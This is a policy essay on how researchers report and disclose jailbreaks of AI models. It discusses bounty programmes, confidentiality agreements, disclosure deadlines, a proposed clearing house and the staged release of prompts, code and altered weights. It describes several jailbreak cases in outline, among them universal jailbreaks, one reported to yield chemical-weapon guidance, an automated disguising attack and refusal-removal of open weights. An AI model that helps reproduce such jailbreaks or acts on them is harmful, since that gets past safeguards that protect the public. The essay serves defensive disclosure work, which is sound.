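The best argument for private reporting and staged release is that people need different parts of a discovery. The developer needs the prompt itself, and Peng and colleagues showed that one example can be enough to block a class of attacks. Other researchers mainly need to know why the prompt worked. Customers and regulators need to know that the safeguards failed and whether the developer has repaired them. An attacker wants a prompt that still works, so withholding it for a few weeks hinders attackers much more than it hinders most defenders.

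The deadline matters as much as the delay. It gives the developer a reason to act and limits the harm if the developer doesn't. In the earlier example, misuse continued for 104 days instead of 14 because the developer ignored a report.

### How software security settled on deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers. It passed reports of flaws to software makers and published advisories once the makers had a fix. Some makers took so long that researchers began posting full details on public mailing lists, partly to force a repair. In 2000, CERT/CC adopted a default limit of 45 days, after which it publishes whether or not a fix is ready. This gives makers time to work and assures researchers that nobody can suppress their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave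 call this kind of arrangement a hard-won compromise.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC handles a report. Experts review each report submitted through an online system called VINCE. If it deserves action, they contact the affected companies and arrange a disclosure date. They can also give the flaw a CVE ID, a number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw, and publish a note for users. Someone who finds a problem in one product rarely checks whether other companies' products share it, so much of CERT/CC's value comes from checking across companies. CERT/CC can't order a company to repair anything, and its main leverage is that it will eventually publish.

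### Where a jailbreak report can go

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that no working equivalent exists for jailbreaks. They say that many developers offer no proper way to report them, that existing programmes impose broad confidentiality agreements, and that developers grade reports about their own models. Both look for jailbreaks, so they know the reporting channels first-hand but would also benefit from better ones. The table combines their account with terms published by OpenAI and Anthropic.

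| Developer and subject | Where a report can go | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Ongoing private programme | Application and confidentiality agreement; $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, other subjects | Public safety programme | Jailbreaks excluded, with case-by-case exceptions |
| Anthropic, chemical to nuclear weapons | Private programme | Application and a confidentiality agreement that outlasts the repair |
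| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Public programme for Fable 5 | No payment; publication after agreeing the timing |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks excluded from its security programme |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | A safety email address | Model issues excluded from its bounty programme |

OpenAI's terms support part of the complaint. The public Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March excludes jailbreaks, though it accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. It has long argued that most jailbreaks don't suit a bounty programme because they aren't separate bugs that can be fixed directly. Like Google's similar objection, this argument doesn't rule out partial fixes, which OpenAI already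 makes after AISI's reports.

For biology, OpenAI has already met one of the essay's demands. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications for two months and offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, before the essay appeared, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward. Participants must still apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding, and it is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

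Anthropic's two programmes have almost opposite disclosure terms. Participants in the weapons programme may not reveal a jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. In explaining its cyber safeguards, Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. It has also written that without well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak instead of reporting it. Yet its open programme pays nothing, so researchers must choose between a reward and the freedom to publish.

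Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber programme because of pressure from the Fable 5 suspension, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. That is plausible, but the risks of disclosure also differ. A tester can demonstrate a cyber jailbreak on harmless practice code, while a report on biological weapons may contain instructions that remain dangerous after the developer has repaired the model. That danger justifies keeping the answers secret permanently, but not the fact that the jailbreak existed. The essay similarly proposes that confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers at any time.

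Google says that disclosure programmes don't suit problems that take years to solve. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack in its security programme and directs reports of prohibited content elsewhere. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback button, they got no acknowledgement and found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method. They quote no reason from Meta or xAI. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

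The essay suggests that companies may ignore reports because they fear lawsuits, since a record that a developer knew about a danger could later help someone prove negligence. This is a possible motive, but the essay gives no evidence that any developer ignored a report for this reason. Silence also might not protect a company much, because the researcher's sent email is itself a record.

The claim about grading is harder to assess because much of the evidence is confidential, although some is public. OpenAI published the target for its GPT-5.5 bounty, and Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks and totals from its bounty tests of Constitutional Classifiers. But participants have no independent appeal if a developer rejects their submission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish detailed grading rules, let outside experts hear appeals, and report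 how often management overrules those experts.

The same companies already accept more openness about ordinary software flaws. Longpre and colleagues found that nine of 12 reporting systems, including the security programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, allow public disclosure. Extending those terms to jailbreaks would therefore be a smaller change than creating new ones.

### One report for several developers

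Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearing house eventually handle jailbreak reports. It would check who is submitting a jailbreak, grade the jailbreak with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. The developers would have a limited time to repair their models. The clearing house would then pay the researcher a bounty funded by the developers and help publish the findings. It would also publish how often each model failed and how long repairs took. In an article for Stanford University, Myers describes an earlier version of the idea, called a Disclosure Coordination Center.

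A clearing house would reduce duplicated work. If 20 researchers each find a jailbreak that affects 12 companies, they could send 20 reports to the clearing house instead of 240 to the companies. But each company that receives a prompt might leak it. If the chance is 1% per company, the chance of at least one leak among 12 is about 11%. The clearing house should therefore test each prompt first and send it only to companies whose models it breaks. Attackers would also have reason to steal the clearing house's own store of unrepaired jailbreaks.

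FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, already does part of this job. Its first questions are whether the flaw has caused harm, whether somebody could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, and the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, whereas the forms in Longpre and colleagues' survey had between 7 and 53 fields in total. The tool then produces a standard file that other software can read. The researcher can download the file or choose who receives it, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy, which reduces the risk of theft.

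*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, a reporting tool released in July as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations. It connects to VINCE, so a jailbreak report could enter CERT/CC's normal process. FLARE-AI doesn't grade jailbreaks, pay researchers or enforce a deadline. Its developers tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

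The Linux Foundation published another proposal in August, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it would give organisations a confidential channel for reporting security incidents, near misses and misbehaviour by agents. It would also notify affected parties and look for recurring failures. That would help companies learn from one another's accidents, but an independent researcher who has found a jailbreak might still need another way to report it.

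### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a jailbreak usually means asking the model for something the developer's usage policy forbids, so the researcher could lose their account or, in principle, face legal action. Some companies promise not to pursue people who look for security flaws in good faith, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company's security programme excludes them.

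In 2024, Longpre and others proposed a safe harbour for AI research, in which developers would commit not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called for combining such protection with systems for reporting flaws. Their article introduced a 34-author paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which lists a lack of legal protection among the main obstacles to repairing flaws. Researchers would have duties too, such as protecting real users' privacy and giving developers time to respond before publishing. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, support the proposal on behalf of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes. Both also co-wrote the paper, so their endorsement isn't independent.

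An attacker who is caught could claim to have been testing. A developer could therefore protect only people who report a successful jailbreak within, say, a week. Honest testers can easily do that, but attackers would have to give up a jailbreak they want to keep using.

A company's promise also can't override criminal law. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be illegal even when it is evidence of a flaw, so FLARE-AI directs people to the authorities instead of accepting it. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined had guidance on this.

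### Releasing the parts separately

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who had disputed Fable 5's security with Anthropic, claimed to have found a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it. He said only that it existed, which gives other attackers no prompt to copy but also gives a developer nothing to reproduce. Withholding a jailbreak does not protect people from attackers who find the same weakness themselves, unless the developer also receives the method.

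A year earlier, according to Dataconomy (2025), Pliny had announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on social media instead of submitting it privately, although OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 contest for people who find such problems.

Researchers can release the details of a jailbreak in stages, instead of releasing everything at once or only an announcement. The table suggests how they could stage the parts of a jailbreak that a developer can fix.

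| Part | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | Suggested release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the weakness | Users and regulators learn that a safeguard failed | A reason to search | Early, unless the description gives the method away |
| Cause | Developers can look for related weaknesses | A direction for their search | After the first repair or the deadline |
| Method | Other testers can repeat the work | An attack, if they have the skill | In outline first, in full when it adds little |
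| Code | Testing becomes faster | An attack that needs less skill | To vetted testers first |
| Prompts | The developer can reproduce and block them | An attack they can use immediately | To affected developers at once, to others after repairs |
| Harmful outputs | Experts can judge how serious the failure is | Possibly the dangerous information itself | To expert graders only |
| Altered weights | Evaluators can measure hidden abilities | A model without refusals that nobody can recall | Not publicly, if they add to what attackers can already download |

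The parts aren't always separable. Even a brief description of the poetry jailbreak, or of the reported three-word prompt in the Fable 5 case, could give the method away.

Two recent papers disclose more than their ethics statements might suggest. One is *Babel*, in which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present an automated attack that disguises harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 83% of requests to GPT-4o, twice the rate of the best earlier method tested. The team restricts access to its code and censors harmful answers, but prints the prompt template, the procedure and an example prompt. Withholding code slows down people who can't program, but it will slow them less as models get better at writing programs from a description.

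Ackles and Whitson (2026), in *Blind Compliance*, study a role-play prompt that hobbyists share openly, and argue that it works like coercive control in an abusive relationship. They remove the examples of harmful content and shorten other passages, but they print most of the prompt and cite the full version, where readers can find the removed material. Reprinting the prompt gives experienced jailbreakers nothing new, though it may introduce it to other readers.

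Both papers censored the harmful answers but released much of what produces them. Censoring the answers protects very little if a released prompt still works, because an attacker can use the prompt to get new ones.

The same list applies to defences. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training a copy to be as dangerous as possible, which is a defence that weakens refusal. OpenAI could publish the test's existence, general method and results, which are what others need to judge its decision to release the model. The specialist training data, harmful answers and altered weights would help attackers far more than readers. The public doesn't need them, though an independent evaluator might.

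Tracebit's context bombs provoke refusal, so they involve no altered weights and needn't produce harmful answers. The sensitive part is their wording, because publishing it helps malware authors and attackers who want to filter it out, as well as other defenders. A staged release would first warn companies that use AI to scan files, so they could take precautions. Asking the model's developer for a fix could disable the defence, since the text would no longer stop a hostile agent whose model ignored it. Keeping the wording secret for long wouldn't help much either, because any intruder who finds the text can copy it.

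### Reputation, released weights and proof

Critics of private reporting worry that delay protects a company's reputation more than it protects the public. This worry is reasonable under the confidentiality agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, because silence can continue after the repair. A fixed deadline that the developer can't extend alone would remove most of the problem. Forty-five days should usually be enough to block a reported technique, since Anthropic retrained its classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks. Removing the cause will take longer, so the deadline should apply to the first repair, and the public notice should state that related attacks may still work.

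Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that are already in use. Apple faced a similar problem in June 2026, when the security company Paradigm Shift published an attack on code that Apple builds permanently into some iPhone chips. Letem světem Applem's *Bezpečnostní noční můra pro Apple* (2026) reports that Paradigm Shift informed Apple beforehand and cooperated with it on the publication, but still released the complete code. Advance notice can therefore be worthwhile even when no update can fix the flaw.

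Full release of the iPhone exploit was easier to defend than full release of a refusal-removal tool would be. Sims reports in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* that an attacker needs physical access to the phone and that newer chips don't have the flaw. Someone using an altered model doesn't need access to anyone else's device, and people can copy the model indefinitely. A researcher who finds a new way to remove refusals still has people to warn before publishing it. Companies that host the model for customers can add classifiers, and developers can reconsider their next release. But the delay should be short if nobody can use the time to respond, and when it ends, the researcher can publish the cause without supplying a one-command tool.

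Outsiders can't check a method they haven't seen. A researcher can partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short code that is calculated from the text and can't practically be reversed. If the researcher later reveals the prompt, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the prompt is the same. Someone could guess a three-word prompt and test the guess against the hash, so the researcher should add a long random string to the prompt before hashing it.

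The hash would prove that the researcher had the prompt when they published the hash, but not that the prompt worked. To show that it worked, an independent tester would have to run it on requests that the researcher didn't choose, and report the success rate and the number of attempts. AISI already tests safeguards for developers, and CAISI checked Anthropic's repair of Fable 5. Such a test could settle Pliny's claim without releasing the prompt, though everyone else would have to trust the tester.
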